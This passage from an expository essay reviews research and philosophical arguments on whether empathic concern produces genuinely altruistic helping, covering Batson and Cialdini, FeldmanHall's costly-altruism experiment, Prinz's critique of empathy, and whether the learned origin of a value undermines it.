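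Statistical control can't easily settle this dispute. People feel more concern for a sister than for a stranger, and they also feel more oneness with her. When two ratings rise together, an analysis tends to attribute the effect to whichever one the researchers measured more accurately.

It is also unclear why oneness would make helping selfish. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because the old woman will be her. But if she chooses overlapping circles to represent her relationship with her sister, she doesn't believe that they are the same person. May argues that the explanation fails for conceptual reasons, whatever the experiments show. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that people don't confuse their bodies, so when one person stubs a toe, the other doesn't feel it in the toe. In that case oneness sounds like closeness, which may well cause concern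 for another person rather than replace it.

Cialdini and colleagues have a stronger point about Batson's method of ruling out selfish motives one at a time, since discomfort might drive helping in one situation and fear of disapproval in another. In the experiment on disapproval, students read notes from Janet, a lonely newcomer who wanted a friend. Those who had imagined her feelings offered to spend more time with her, even when sealed envelopes ensured that nobody would know if they refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that religious students might still have thought God would know.

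In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between concern and helping in a preregistered study of 680 people, so the link is fairly secure. Batson's experiments also make it unlikely that people who feel concern help simply to escape their own discomfort, but the experiments can't rule out every selfish motive.

### Concern and distress when money is at stake

FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015), in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, studied people who could make money by hurting someone. The 17 people in their analysis each started with £20 and made 20 decisions in a brain scanner. In each decision they could keep up to £1, and a random multiplier could turn the money they had left into as much as £200. The more they kept, the stronger the shock to a person they had met. After each decision they watched a prerecorded video of that person's reaction, presented as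 live, and rated their own distress. They could leave at any time without losing their hourly pay.

On average, they kept £12.71. People whose questionnaire answers showed a stronger tendency to feel concern gave up more money, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation between the tendency to feel personal distress and money given up was only 0.16, not reliably different from zero. But with so few people, the true correlation for distress could easily be as high as the one for concern. People also tended to choose a weaker shock after one that had distressed them more, so distress did influence their decisions from moment to moment.

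People high in concern had more activity in several brain regions linked to reward, including the dopamine area of the midbrain, while watching the results of their more generous choices. FeldmanHall and colleagues see this as a sign that concern motivates costly help. But this activity, like reward activity during charitable giving, doesn't establish what people wanted. Morillo would say they wanted the reward, while Butler would say they were pleased because they had spared someone pain.

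### Helping from principle or habit

People may also help for reasons that are neither selfish nor altruistic. Someone might return a lost wallet because it is the right thing to do, without feeling anything for its owner. Batson acknowledged that no clear evidence shows whether upholding a principle can be an ultimate goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people may want to follow various social norms as an end in itself, and that defenders of altruism have hardly begun to rule this out.

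Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) suggest that some helping serves no goal and happens because the brain repeats actions that were rewarded before. The same rewards could therefore produce either a wish for someone's welfare or a habit of being helpful. But habits are inflexible, so a woman who takes soup to her neighbour purely out of habit will bring it even when he has just eaten. If she wants him to be well, she will notice when he needs something else, such as a lift to the doctor.

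Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on empathy, by which he means feeling an emotion that you take someone else to have. If you see one person help another, you feel admiration, while the person helped feels gratitude. You can be angry at a pickpocket whose victim hasn't noticed the theft, and condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone's suffering. Prinz thinks children could learn to condemn harm by being punished and by imitating angry adults, since being shouted at or sent to their rooms would teach them to associate hurting people with bad feelings. He attributes psychopaths' failure to learn this mainly to their weak fear and sadness, which make punishment less effective.

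Prinz may well be right that people can make moral judgements without sharing anyone's feelings. But sharing a feeling is different from having a feeling on someone's behalf. A father who sees a large dog run at his small daughter is afraid for her, even if she is delighted. Prinz treats this kind of concern separately and finds it admirable, though of limited use to morality. Punishment, like the learning Blair describes, could teach a child to avoid hurting people, but it couldn't teach the child to comfort them. So even if morality doesn't require empathy, a morality without it would leave out much of what we want from people who care about us.

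### Whether the origin of a value is a reason to distrust it

Suppose a woman learns that she came to love her father largely because his good moods led to games. That origin is not in itself a reason to trust her love less. Similarly, someone who learned the times tables to earn gold stars still knows that seven times eight is fifty-six, and can check it by counting.

The origin of a belief matters more when we have no independent way to check it. The philosopher Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), imagines discovering that a pill gave you your belief about who won the Battle of Waterloo. You should stop relying on the belief until you find other evidence, because the pill would have worked whether or not the belief was true. Joyce thinks our evolved moral beliefs are in a similar position. Reward learning raises the same worry, because with a different history of rewards,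 you might have felt sure that other people's suffering didn't matter. In the experiment by Englis and colleagues, people who had pleasant experiences while others were in distress became less sympathetic.

But the woman's wish for her father to be well is not a belief, so it can't be false. She can accept the story about the games and still want him to be well. The story is more of a threat to her belief that his welfare matters whatever anyone feels about it, because reward could have produced that belief even if it were false. People who agree with Hume that morality rests on feeling avoid this problem, but they can't say that a person who has learned to enjoy cruelty is mistaken about a fact.

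Knowing where our concern came from can help us correct it. If a kitten's cry upsets us more than a crab's struggles because kittens look and sound like babies, the difference in our feelings is poor evidence about which animal suffers more. That is a reason to find out more about crabs, but not to care less about the kitten, whose pain doesn't depend on why we noticed it.
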